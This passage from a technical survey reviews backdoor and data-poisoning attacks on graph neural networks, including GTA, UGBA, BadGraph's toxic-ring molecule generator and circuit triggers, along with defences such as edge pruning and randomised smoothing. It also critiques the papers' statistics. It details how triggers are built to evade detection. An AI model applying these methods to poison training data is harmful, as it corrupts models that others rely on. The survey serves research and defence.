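On Twitter, placement makes a large difference. The ASR for the densest group is 28%, the same as the share of fake accounts without a trigger that passed as genuine after poisoning, so the trigger appears to have had no effect there. This is possibly because the 13 most closely connected contacts already share most of their possible edges, so a pattern with a density of 0.8 changes little or even removes edges. If so, the ASR should also have dropped on COLLAB, whose graphs have about the same average density, but it did not. On Bitcoin, the best and worst placements differ by five or six of 110 transactions, which could easily be due to chance.

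Random placement is therefore the safest of the four choices. But a fraudster can most easily change links among accounts they control, and if those accounts already follow each other, they may well form the densest group in the network.

*Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021) used GNNExplainer to choose where to place the trigger. GNNExplainer estimates which nodes and features contributed most to a trained GNN's prediction. The paper placed the trigger on the most important nodes, the least important nodes or random ones, with the same density and poisoning rate as Zhang and colleagues.

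| Data and model | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Facebook, GIN | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Facebook, GraphSAGE | 64% | 67% | 70% |

Placing the trigger on the least important nodes works about as well as placing it on random ones for GIN, and somewhat better for GraphSAGE. Placing it on the most important nodes usually works worst. Xu and colleagues think this is because the trigger then destroys the structure that distinguishes the classes, so the GNN uses more of its capacity to tell ordinary graphs apart and has less left to learn the trigger.

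They got a similar result for node classification, where the trigger was a set of altered feature values rather than a subgraph. Overwriting the features that an explanation method ranked lowest gave an ASR of 84% on the citation network Cora and 96% on CiteSeer. Both were within 2 percentage points of the ASR from overwriting randomly chosen features.

The main advantage Xu and colleagues claim for placing triggers at the least important nodes is that the triggers are harder to detect, but they did not test this with a detector. Their method takes less than a second per graph, but it works by explaining a trained model, so an attacker without access to the victim's model would need a surrogate. The gain over random placement is at most 5 points, which may not justify the effort.

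### Attaching a trigger instead of overwriting edges

These attacks all overwrite edges that were already in the graph. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) instead adds a new subgraph and joins it to a random node of the host graph with a single edge, keeping all the original edges. It also plants three triggers at once, each with its own target class, so the attacker can choose among three labels at test time.

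They compared this with an overwriting attack on five datasets, using a GCN as the model. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are image datasets converted into graphs, and the two Reddit datasets have degree as their only node feature. The ASR columns give the attack success rate for each of the three triggers, in order.

| | Accuracy without poisoning | Overwriting: ASR | Overwriting: clean accuracy | Attaching: ASR | Attaching: clean accuracy |
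|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.60% | 3%, 22%, 78% | 18.06% | all above 99% | 90.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.56% | all at least 99% | 51.67% | all above 99% | 51.81% |
| ENZYMES | 59.17% | 20%, 14%, 75% | 25.00% | 93%, 89%, 94% | 55.83% |
| Reddit-12k | 49.64% | 58%, 87%, 57% | 48.72% | all above 98% | 49.14% |
| Reddit-5k | 56.56% | 64%, 82%, 37% | 56.46% | all above 96% | 56.26% |

Attaching worked on all five. On CIFAR-10 it also worked with four types of GNN, and using two to five connecting edges instead of one made no real difference.

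#### How many graphs are in "1%"

On CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues report that all three triggers still exceed 99.7% at a "poisoning ratio" of 1%. That ratio applies separately to each trigger and to each class except that trigger's target. The training set has 45,000 graphs in ten classes. If the classes are equal in size, 1% is 45 graphs from each of nine classes, or 405 graphs per trigger. The three triggers together use 1,215 graphs, which is 2.7% of the training set. All of these graphs are mislabeled, because the attacker takes none from the target class.

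In general, with $m$ triggers, $c$ equal classes and a stated ratio $r$, the true poisoning rate is

$$r\cdot m\cdot\frac{c-1}{c}.$$

The default ratio of 5%, which produced the results in the table, therefore poisons 6,075 graphs on CIFAR-10, or 13.5% of the training set. With ten triggers at the same ratio, 45% of the training set carries a trigger and a false label, yet clean accuracy was 49.43%, only 3 points lower than without poisoning. With three triggers at a ratio of 30%, 81% of the training set is poisoned, and clean accuracy fell to 41%. An attack that poisons 2.7% of the graphs is still efficient, but the converted figure is the one comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 5%.

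#### Is the overwriting attack a fair comparison?

Khan and colleagues argue that overwriting fails because the triggers interfere with each other and distort the host graphs. Some interference would be expected, because their triggers all have the same size and density, and Zhang and colleagues' results with random triggers suggest that a GNN trained on overwritten graphs learns little else about a trigger. If the GNN could detect a trigger but not tell which one it was, it would divide the triggered graphs between the three target classes in the same proportions whichever trigger was used, and the three success rates would add up to about 100%. They add up to 103% on MNIST and 109% on ENZYMES.

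The collapse in MNIST accuracy is harder to explain. About 86% of the training graphs were clean and correctly labelled, yet the model classified only 18% of clean test graphs correctly. Always guessing the same digit would score about 10%. With the same relative trigger size, density and poisoning ratio, the attack lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10, which also consists of image graphs in ten classes. Overwriting had almost no effect on clean accuracy in the two Reddit datasets either. The MNIST result seems at least as likely to come from a training failure as from a general weakness of overwriting.

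The settings also favour attaching triggers over overwriting. Khan and colleagues ran the overwriting attack with the parameters of their own attack, including a density of 0.2 on Reddit found by cross-validation, and did not tune the overwriting attack separately. They also did not compare the two methods with a single trigger, the task overwriting attacks were built for. Their results are good evidence that several attached triggers can coexist in one model, but much weaker evidence that overwritten triggers cannot.

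#### What the model learns from an attached trigger

On CIFAR-10, the size and density of the attached subgraph hardly affected the ASR, which was at least 99% for every trigger size from 2% to 30% of the average graph and above 99.7% at every density from 0.2 to 1. The smallest triggers had only two or three nodes. Their randomly generated node features probably account for much of the result, although Khan and colleagues did not test triggers with ordinary features.

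On Reddit-12k, where node degrees are the model's only input features, trigger size and density matter a great deal. Large triggers worked best when they were sparse, and small ones when they were denser. A node in an Erdős–Rényi trigger with $t$ nodes and density $\rho$ has $\rho(t-1)$ edges to other trigger nodes on average. For the settings that worked best, this is about two to eight edges, while nodes in the clean graphs average just over two. The best combination was a trigger of about 39 nodes at a density of 0.2, which leaves the host graph's own edges intact but adds roughly 150 to the existing 457, an increase of about a third.

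Khan and colleagues also found that attaching the trigger to random nodes gave an ASR above 99.8%, slightly higher than the 97.8% to 99.4% from choosing nodes by degree or similarity. They describe this as a test on Reddit-12k, but the figures for random placement are identical to those for CIFAR-10 and differ from the main Reddit results. The comparison may mix two datasets, so it is weak evidence about the effect of placement.

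### Triggers in molecules and circuits

Atoms and logic gates cannot be linked in arbitrary patterns the way a user's contacts can. Xu and colleagues' trigger for Mutagenicity has six or seven nodes at a density of 0.8, so each node has four or five edges within the trigger, plus any edges to the rest of the molecule. A carbon atom can form at most four bonds, so most of the resulting graphs could not exist as molecules, and a basic chemistry check would reject them before training. The graphs are easy for a GNN to recognise, however, which may help explain the ASR of 98% on GIN.

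#### Circuits that still have to work

*PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) attacked two GNNs that inspect circuit designs. GNN4TJ looks for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes that leak secrets from a chip or disrupt it. GNN4IP compares two designs to determine whether one is a pirated copy. Both convert a circuit's code into a graph, so an attacker has to change the code rather than edit the graph directly.

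Alrahis and colleagues broke a small benchmark circuit by inserting an Erdős–Rényi trigger. Random edges can, for example, make two components drive the same wire, which design rules forbid. A usable trigger has to obey these rules, leave the circuit's function unchanged, and pass coverage tests, which simulate the circuit and flag signals that never change and statements that never run. Adding a constant and then subtracting it again satisfies the first two conditions, but in their example only one bit in eight changed during simulation. They settled on a chain of operations that cancel out but make every bit change.

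Their attacker trains the model on the victim's behalf, as a cloud provider might, and an accomplice supplies the malicious circuits. This attacker can poison any share of the data, unlike the contributor in Zhang and colleagues' scenario. Against GNN4IP, a trigger equal to 2% of the circuit had an ASR of 67% with 10% of the training data poisoned and 100% with 60% poisoned. A trigger equal to 20% of the circuit reached 100% with 20% poisoned, and clean accuracy stayed at 100%. The 74 circuits are all versions of three designs, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar design.

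The results for Trojan detection are less convincing. Each of the three datasets has 29 circuits, with only five to eight for testing, and a poisoning rate of 15% means four graphs. With triggers equal to 20% of the circuit, the average ASR was 83%, but average clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57%. A customer who tested the model before accepting it would have a good chance of noticing. Almost all of the test circuits contain Trojans, so a model with 57% accuracy must already miss many of them when there is no trigger. The paper doesn't report this miss rate as a baseline for the ASR. Larger triggers improved both ASR and clean accuracy, which averaged 78% with triggers equal to 50% of the circuit.

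Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, reduced the loss of accuracy by training a second GNN to recognise the same trigger and then overrule the Trojan detector. The attack success rate was 80% to 87.5% with triggers 20% the size of the circuit and 100% with triggers 50% its size. With the larger triggers, clean accuracy matched the original detector's. The attacker has to deliver the modified system, so poisoning the training data alone would not be enough.

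The trigger must preserve the circuit's function, so its operations cancel out, and standard design software removes redundant logic. Alrahis and colleagues ran circuits with and without the trigger through such software and got identical lists of gates. This helps the attacker hide the trigger, since no trace of it remains in the finished chip. It is also a weakness, because an owner who optimises every circuit before passing it to the GNN would remove the trigger.

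#### A subgraph as the output

*BadGraph* (Ye, Chen and Dai, 2025) backdoors 3M-Diffusion, a model that generates molecules from written descriptions. The trigger is a word or phrase in the description, such as "[THIIRANE]". The attacker wants the generated molecule to contain a particular subgraph, ethylene sulfide, which is a ring of two carbon atoms and one sulphur atom that could make the molecule unstable or toxic.

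The poisoned training molecules have to be chemically possible, so the attacker can attach the ring only where an atom is able to form another bond. 3M-Diffusion also limits each molecule to 30 atoms. Ye and colleagues leave out molecules that have no suitable place for the ring.

Here the ASR is the share of descriptions with the trigger for which the model generates a molecule containing the ring. Ye and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets:

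| Poisoning rate | ChEBI-20 | PubChem | PCDes | MoMu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 33% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| 14% | 58% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| 24% | 76% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 34% | 80% | 82% | 85% | 86% |

The paper's main claim is an ASR of 50% with less than 10% of the data poisoned, but this holds only for MoMu. MoMu and PCDes use the same training set, so the 9-point gap between them at that rate must come from the test descriptions or from chance. These poisoning rates are all high compared with the 5% that Zhang and colleagues needed for an ASR of 82% on Twitter. This may be partly because generating a specific structure is harder than choosing one of two labels.

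Control experiments on PubChem, with 34% of the data poisoned, show that the attack needs changes to both the text and the molecule. When Ye and colleagues added only the trigger phrase, the model never produced the ring. When they added only the ring, 36% of outputs contained it, close to its share of the training data, and the model's ordinary outputs changed noticeably. When they added both, 82% of outputs contained the ring. The ASR also depended on where the phrase appeared in the description: 82% at the start, 71% after a random sentence and 66% at the end.

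Both the clean and the poisoned models generated only chemically valid molecules in these tests, so a validity check could not tell the models apart. Ye and colleagues also replaced the rare ethylene sulfide with thiophene, a common and stable ring of four carbon atoms and one sulfur atom. The ASR rose to 89%, with slightly less of the data poisoned. A model may generate a common pattern more easily because it has already seen many examples, though this familiarity would make the pattern a poor trigger for a classifier.

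## Triggers generated for each graph or node

When every poisoned graph contains the same subgraph, a defender only has to find it once. Even an owner who has the trained model but not the training data can look for it. Neural Cleanse, a method from research on image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that moves inputs from all other classes into a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target.

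Xi and colleagues adapted this search to graphs and tried it on a clean model and three backdoored ones. The target class was noticeably easier to reach when all graphs shared one trigger, but when each graph had its own trigger, the results looked much like those of the clean model. The graph-specific triggers came from GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), which trains a small neural network, the generator, to produce a different trigger for each graph.

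### GTA: a trigger fitted to its surroundings

GTA starts with a random group of nodes in the graph it will alter. An attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, computes a vector $z_i$ for each node $i$ in the group. Each vector describes the node and the part of the graph around it.

The generator turns the vectors into a trigger with the same number of nodes. Nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge in the trigger if

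$$\cos(W_c z_i,\,W_c z_j)\ \geq\ \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the new features of node $i$ are $\sigma(W_f z_i+b_f)$, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The attacker trains $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$ once and uses them for every graph, so two molecules get different triggers only because their atoms have different vectors.

GTA then looks for the group of nodes that needs the fewest edge changes to match the trigger, and replaces that group with the trigger. No fast method is known for finding an exact match in every graph, so the search builds partial matches and drops each one as soon as it is worse than the best match found so far. Moving the trigger to a new group changes the vectors, which changes the trigger, so GTA repeats these steps for a limited number of rounds.

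The trigger and the model depend on each other in a similar way, since every new trigger calls for a retrained model. Xi and colleagues write this as a two-level optimisation, in which one minimisation contains another:

$$g_t^*=\arg\min_{g_t}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t),\,g_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(g_t)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,\,g_t).$$

For any trigger $g_t$, solving the inner problem gives model parameters $\theta^*$ that preserve the model's behaviour on clean graphs. Solving the outer problem gives the trigger that works best on the resulting model. The loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the distance between the vectors of triggered graphs and real graphs from the target class. The loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is the distance between the altered and original models' vectors for the same clean graph. Both losses use vectors instead of predicted labels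 because GTA, as published, alters a pretrained encoder, and the attacker does not know which classifier the victim will add to it.

In each round, GTA updates the model for a few steps with the trigger fixed, then updates the generator, then chooses new locations for the triggers. This avoids solving the inner problem in full each time, but small errors build up, so GTA also retrains the model thoroughly periodically, for example every 20 rounds.

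For whole graphs, the printed formulas omit the step that plants the backdoor. The loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ compares the two models only on graphs without triggers, and the original parameters already bring it to zero. Solving the inner problem would therefore not plant a backdoor, and training the generator against an unchanged model would be an evasion attack. Xi and colleagues describe the periodic retraining as "based on the current trigger", which suggests that the model does train on triggered graphs in practice.

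"Graph Backdoor" compares GTA with two attacks that use one trigger for all graphs. The first uses a complete subgraph as the trigger and optimises a single feature vector shared by all its nodes. The second optimises the trigger's edges and the features of each node. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR). WinMal contains call graphs of Windows programs, and AIDS and Toxicant contain molecules. The last two rows give results for node classification, each on one large network.

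| | Shared complete subgraph | Shared optimised trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinMal | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| AIDS | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Toxicant | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| Bitcoin | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% |
| Facebook | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% |

Optimising a single shared trigger added 5 to 17 points over the complete subgraph. Fitting the trigger to each graph added another 2.5 points on AIDS and up to 21 on Bitcoin, so a good part of GTA's lead over simple triggers comes from optimisation rather than tailoring. Xi and colleagues think tailoring matters more in the two large networks because those networks vary more in structure from place to place.

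A generator can also produce triggers that meet constraints set by the data. Xi and colleagues tested GTA on a detector that identifies malicious Android apps from their call graphs. They let the attack add only calls that do nothing, so that the altered apps would still work, and installed the apps to check. When the trigger could change only the graph's edges, the ASR was 94.3%, compared with 97.2% without the restriction. The dataset has only 211 apps, and they concede that someone who decompiled an app might find the idle calls and remove them.

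### Deleting the least similar edges

GTA limits how many edges it changes, but not how much the trigger's features differ from those of its neighbours. Many real networks show homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels. In a citation network, for example, papers mostly cite papers on related subjects. An edge between two very dissimilar nodes is therefore a little suspicious.

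Dai and colleagues based a simple defence on this. For each edge, it computes the cosine similarity of the two nodes' feature vectors, $\text{sim}(a,b)=a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It then deletes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity. A stricter version also discards the training labels of the nodes that those edges connected.

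They tested it against a GraphSAGE model on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes. The attacker poisoned 2,400 nodes by attaching a three-node trigger to each and giving those nodes the target label. This test therefore uses GTA's generator to poison training data, not to accompany an altered model. The two fixed triggers are random subgraphs, one with features copied from real nodes and the other with features drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real nodes' features.

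| | No defence | Edges deleted | Edges deleted, labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, copied features | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Fixed trigger, drawn features | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

GTA had the highest ASR without a defence and the lowest with one. Its training rewards only features that the model responds to, and the features a model recognises most easily are probably ones that real neighbours don't have. The defence can also work without finding the whole trigger, because cutting the edge between the trigger and the host node stops messages from passing between them.

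(The figures for the fixed triggers are less certain than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two attacks reach 75.5% and 85.9% with 2,400 poisoned nodes and no defence. Only GTA's figure is the same in both places.)

Most of the deleted edges are genuine. The training graph contains 80% of the nodes and so perhaps 750,000 of the network's 1.17 million edges, of which the defence deletes about 75,000. A three-node trigger has at most three internal edges and one that attaches it to the host, so 2,400 triggers account for no more than 9,600. Dai and colleagues call the effect on accuracy negligible, and on the graph poisoned by GTA, accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 64.5%. On a clean graph, however, it fell from 65.5% to 62.2%, so an owner whom nobody has attacked would lose accuracy by using the defence.

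In the experiments, the ASR of GTA, an existing attack, was 37% with 80 poisoned nodes and 62% with 240, and it passed 90% only with 2,400.

### UGBA: fewer nodes and similar neighbours

Dai and colleagues designed UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) to need fewer poisoned nodes and to keep working after edges are deleted. It attacks node classification by attaching new nodes, whereas GTA replaces existing ones.

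#### Which nodes to poison

If the attacker picks nodes at random, several may be near-duplicates that teach the model the same thing. UGBA instead trains a GCN on the clean graph and uses its node vectors to sort the unlabelled nodes of each non-target class into clusters. A node near the centre of a cluster is typical of many others, so a trigger that works there will probably work on them too. Nodes with many edges are a poor choice because a false label on one of them can affect all its neighbours and lower the model's accuracy. Each node $v$ therefore gets a score

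$$m(v)=\lVert h_v-h_c\rVert_2+\lambda\,\deg(v),$$

where $h_v$ is its vector, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster, $\deg(v)$ is its number of edges and $\lambda$ sets how much the edges count.

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a node that lies 0.5 from its centre and has 4 edges scores 0.54, while a node that lies 2.0 from its centre and has 40 edges scores 2.4. By Dai and colleagues' reasoning, the attacker should poison the first node, but they say to choose the nodes with the highest scores, which would mean the second. They give this instruction both beside the formula and with the full algorithm. They almost certainly meant "lowest", but we can't tell from the paper alone which rule produced the results.

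Every selection rule tested did better than random selection, which gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) on the citation network Pubmed and on OGB-arxiv. Results with random selection also varied more from run to run.

#### The generator and its penalty

UGBA's generator takes only the host node's features as input and produces the features and edges of up to three trigger nodes. It computes a number for each possible edge and rounds it to 0 or 1 when building the trigger. Rounding would leave no gradient to learn from, so training computes the updates using the unrounded numbers.

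The two-level structure is the same as in GTA, but here the inner problem does train on triggered nodes. A surrogate GCN learns from the poisoned graph for five steps at a time, and then the generator takes a step to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_g+\beta\sum_{v}\ \sum_{(j,k)\in\mathcal{E}_v}\max\big(0,\ T-\text{sim}(x_j,x_k)\big).$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_g$, is small when the surrogate assigns triggered nodes to the target class. The second is the penalty for edges that join dissimilar nodes. The set $\mathcal{E}_v$ contains the edges inside node $v$'s trigger and the edge that attaches the trigger to $v$. The features of the two nodes joined by an edge are $x_j$ and $x_k$, $T$ is the similarity threshold, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $T=0.8$, an edge with similarity 0.6 adds 0.2 to the sum, and an edge with similarity 0.9 adds nothing. Both terms cover all nodes in the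 training graph, not only the poisoned ones, so that the generator will also work on nodes that join the network later.

#### What the penalty achieved

The table gives the ASR averaged over three victim models: GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, which uses attention. The Flickr dataset links images that share properties.

| | Poisoned nodes | GTA | GTA, edges deleted | UGBA | UGBA, edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
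| Cora | 10 | 90% | 18% | 97% | 99% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 92% | 28% | 97% | 93% |
| Flickr | 80 | 89% | 0% | 97% | 90% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75% | 0.01% | 97% | 93% |

(For Pubmed without a defence, the paper gives averages of 87% for GTA and 92% for UGBA, but its results for the three models average 92% and 97%. The table uses the latter.)

On OGB-arxiv, UGBA withstands edge deletion much better than GTA. When both attacks use GraphSAGE and 160 poisoned nodes, edge deletion lowers GTA's success rate from 55.5% to 0.1% and UGBA's from 91.0% to 89.7%. UGBA's 93.07% success rate after edge deletion is not directly comparable with GTA's fall from 94.8% to 1.4%, because that GTA test used only GraphSAGE and 2,400 poisoned nodes.

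The 90% average on Flickr includes only 72% on GAT, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points over five runs, so the attack must have failed badly in at least one of them. When Dai and colleagues trained the generator without the similarity penalty, the ASR fell by a wide margin under the stricter defence, which is good evidence that the penalty protects the triggers. UGBA also outperformed attacks that inject nodes only at test time.

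#### How small is 160?

Dai and colleagues poison 160 of the 169,343 nodes in OGB-arxiv, or 0.09%, which they present as a very small share. The share is larger among labelled nodes, the only ones that enter the training loss. Only 10% of nodes are labelled, and the paper doesn't say whether that means 10% of the whole network (about 16,900 nodes) or of the training graph (about 13,500). The poisoned nodes make up 0.9% of the labelled set in the first case and 1.2% in the second. On Cora, the 10 poisoned nodes are 0.4% of the network but about 4% of the labelled nodes.

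All 160 nodes also get the same label. If the 40 classes were equal in size, each would have 340 to 420 genuine labelled nodes, and the attack would enlarge the target class by 38% to 47%. An owner who knew roughly how large each class should be could notice the increase without inspecting the edges.

#### The attacker's threshold and the defender's

To survive edge deletion, UGBA needs the attacker's threshold $T$ to be higher than the defender's cut-off. Deleting the bottom 10% of edges sets that cut-off at about 0.8 on OGB-arxiv and 0.2 on Pubmed. When Dai and colleagues varied $T$, UGBA survived only with values above 0.8 and 0.2, respectively.

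The defender could delete more edges but would lose more accuracy, and all the tests in the paper delete about 10%. The attacker can measure the similarity of real edges and aim for a typical value, so any cut-off that removed such triggers would also remove a large share of the real edges.

### Similar direction, unusual features

Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two vectors, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1 although the second is ten times as long. UGBA's penalty therefore can't prevent a trigger node from having features far outside the range of real ones. A defender who checks each node for outlying features may find triggers that edge deletion misses.

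*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of unusual trigger features with an attack called DPGBA. According to Liu and Li's *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), DPGBA trains two networks against each other. One generates the trigger's features and the other is trained to tell them apart from the features of real nodes, so the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. DPGBA also has components that help the victim's model memorise these less conspicuous triggers.

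Liu and Li also compared DPGBA with UGBA under a defence they call OD. For victims trained in the ordinary way, on labelled nodes, the results were:

| | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69% | 72% |
| Pubmed | 79% | 66% |
| Facebook | 80% | 80% |
| OGB-arxiv | 53% | 58% |

DPGBA has no consistent lead here, but the comparison may not test what DPGBA was designed for. In the main text, Liu and Li say that OD detects anomalies in the distribution of the data. In the appendix, they describe it as deleting edges between dissimilar nodes and discarding those nodes' labels. This is the stricter of Dai and colleagues' two defences, and UGBA was built to withstand it. If the appendix is right, the table provides little evidence of how the attacks perform against outlier detection.

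### Triggers made only of features

*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier generated triggers can contain values that no real node would have. For graph classification, its attack, ABARC, changes no edges. It picks 20% of a graph's nodes at random and gives them all the same new features. Each value starts at the graph's average and rises as far as three limits allow. The graph's features must keep a minimum cosine similarity to the originals, each value must stay within the range found in the data, and whole-number features must remain whole numbers.

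These limits guarantee little, since the paper's own example keeps every value within its permitted range but puts two atoms in the same place. The example alters two atoms in a ten-atom molecule, where each atom has four features: atomic number, valence and two coordinates. Both atoms end up with an atomic number of 6, a valence of 1 and the same pair of coordinates.

With access to 1% of each dataset, ABARC had an ASR of at least 96% on molecules, proteins and fingerprints, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Without a defence, GTA and Zhang and colleagues' fixed subgraph did about as well, but a version of GTA that optimises only the trigger's edges reached no more than 62% on AIDS. Differences of a point or two mean little, since the protein test used only about 56 triggered graphs. In that test, the fixed subgraph reached 98%, but Wang and colleagues measured 73% for it on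 PROTEINS with 10% of the training graphs poisoned. One possible reason is that Dong and colleagues' target class makes up 60% of the proteins, so a classifier may often choose it even without the trigger. They report no baseline that would test this explanation.

ABARC's advantage appeared under randomised smoothing. This defence makes many copies of a graph, deletes random nodes and features from each one, and takes a majority vote over the predictions. With 40% of nodes deleted and 40% of the remaining features set to zero, the ASR on AIDS (using a GCN) changed as follows:

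| | No defence | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph | 98% | 75% |
| GTA | 99% | 87% |
| ABARC | 99% | 94% |

Trigger size alone, rather than the similarity limit, could explain this. If each node survives random deletion with probability 0.6, a three-node subgraph stays complete in only $0.6^3$, or 22%, of the copies. ABARC's trigger covers 20% of the nodes, and it still covers about 20% of the remaining nodes after deletion. Tightening the similarity limit lowered the ASR, as expected when the trigger must be fainter.

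For node classification, ABARC changes 30% of the target node's features, chosen with GNNExplainer, and deletes the node's edges to dissimilar neighbours so that their messages do not weaken the trigger's effect. With access to 5% of the dataset, it had an ASR of at least 96% in nearly every test. On Cora with a GCN, randomised smoothing lowered UGBA's ASR from 94% to 83%, while ABARC's rose from 96% to 100%.

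The Cora attack seems unlikely to satisfy its own limits. Each of Cora's 1,433 features records whether a paper contains a certain word from a fixed list, and the attack would set about 430 of them to 1. The similarity between the old and new features is then at most $\sqrt{m/430}$, where $m$ is the number of listed words that the paper originally contained. This similarity must exceed 0.5, so $m$ must be at least 108. Even a paper that met this condition could end up with four times as many listed words as before, which would be easy to spot. Dong and colleagues did not test ABARC against edge deletion, although the attack removes many of the edges that this defence would cut.

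### Triggers for models trained in different ways

A generator learns from a surrogate model, so its triggers may depend on how the attacker trained that surrogate. Liu and Li made triggers with a GCN trained on labelled nodes from Pubmed and tested them on other victim models. On a GAT trained the same way, UGBA and DPGBA both had an ASR of about 93%. The ASR was 38% for UGBA and 20% for DPGBA on GraphPrompt, a prompt learning method that keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and learns a small addition, the prompt, to adapt it to a new task.

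Liu and Li's attack, CP-GBA, replaces the generator with a pool of subgraphs. *Attack by Yourself* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same people, introduced EUMC, which also uses a trigger pool. EUMC takes its subgraphs from the graph under attack and has several target classes, so the attacker can choose at test time which label a node should get.

CP-GBA builds its trigger pool from real nodes of the target class. It collects the nodes around each labelled node in that class, clusters the resulting subgraphs and keeps the most typical. For each host node, it then attaches the trigger whose nodes are most similar to the host on average. A pool of 20 triggers was enough on Cora, and triggers with more than five nodes brought no gain.

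The attacker refines the pool with the same two-level scheme as UGBA, including a similarity penalty, but in the inner problem keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and trains only a prompt and a small classifier. A prompt is an addition to the input that steers a model without retraining it. Liu and Li reason that a trigger trained alongside a prompt will also work on unfamiliar models.

They tested this on supervised learning, prompt learning and contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels by making it give similar vectors to altered copies of the same data. The table gives the ASR without a defence, averaged over the three.

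| | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63% | 44% | 96% |
| Pubmed | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Facebook | 65% | 48% | 94% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70% | 73% | 92% |

Deleting dissimilar edges changed CP-GBA's averages by no more than one percentage point. The averages were still 88% to 91% against RIGBD, a newer defence based on dropping random edges.

CP-GBA's lead is large, but the victim models had more in common with the attacker's surrogate than the three categories suggest. The attacker pretrained the surrogate's encoder on Cora with GRACE, which is also one of the two contrastive methods among the victims. The prompt-learning victims also used an encoder pretrained on Cora. A stricter test would give the victims encoders pretrained on different data with different methods.

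Some of the prompt-learning victims were also very poor classifiers. On Cora, CP-GBA had an ASR of 99% against models whose clean accuracy was 34%. A high ASR can even mean that the model assigns almost everything to the target class. This seems to have happened on Pubmed with contrastive learning, where GTA reached 100% while clean accuracy fell from 84% to 20%.

Liu and Li also tried to show that the triggers transfer because of prompts, by refining the pool with supervised or contrastive surrogates instead. On Cora, the ASR was 96% with the best prompt method, 92% with the better contrastive one and 84% with a supervised GCN. But the clean accuracy in these three tests was 34%, 77% and 82%, close to what victims trained in each of the three ways achieve. The victim seems to have changed along with the surrogate, in which case either could explain the differences in ASR.

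Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They claim that a well-trained GNN can produce any vector given the right input, so some addition to the graph must always lead to the desired output. But they prove only that a GNN can produce each of a finite number of class labels. Even if the stronger claim were true, it would imply only that a suitable addition exists for each model, not that one small trigger works on many models at once.

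## Poisoned samples whose labels are correct

A wrong label is probably the easiest part of a poisoned sample to check. A reviewer who knows nothing about triggers may still notice that a fake Twitter account is marked "genuine". Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, describe how a dataset owner could automate this check by using GNNExplainer to find subgraphs typical of each class, then flagging any graph that lacks those of its labelled class. Many attackers also cannot control labels. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the dataset owner's experts often do the labelling, and that platforms keep the results in protected systems.

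A clean-label attacker therefore poisons only samples that already belong to the target class. To make fake accounts pass as genuine, the attacker inserts the trigger into the contact networks of genuine accounts and leaves their labels unchanged. About half of the poisoned graphs in the basic Twitter attack happened to belong to the target class already.

### Why training has little need of the trigger

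A model with two inputs shows the difference. Let $x$ be a natural feature that is 1 for a typical genuine account and −1 for a typical fake one, and let $z$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model's probability for "genuine" is

$$p=\sigma(wx+vz),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Suppose that training on clean accounts has set $w=2$, while $v$ is still 0 because no clean account contains the trigger. With $y=1$ for the label "genuine", the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the trigger weight is

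$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}=(p-y)\,z.$$

A triggered fake account passes as genuine once $v$ exceeds 2. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 1, run on one type of poisoned account at a time with $w$ held at 2.

| | Fake account relabelled "genuine" | Genuine account, label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Initial $p$ | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Initial gradient on $v$ | −0.88 | −0.12 |
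| $v$ after three steps | 2.22 | 0.32 |
| Steps until $v$ exceeds 2 | 3 | 49 |

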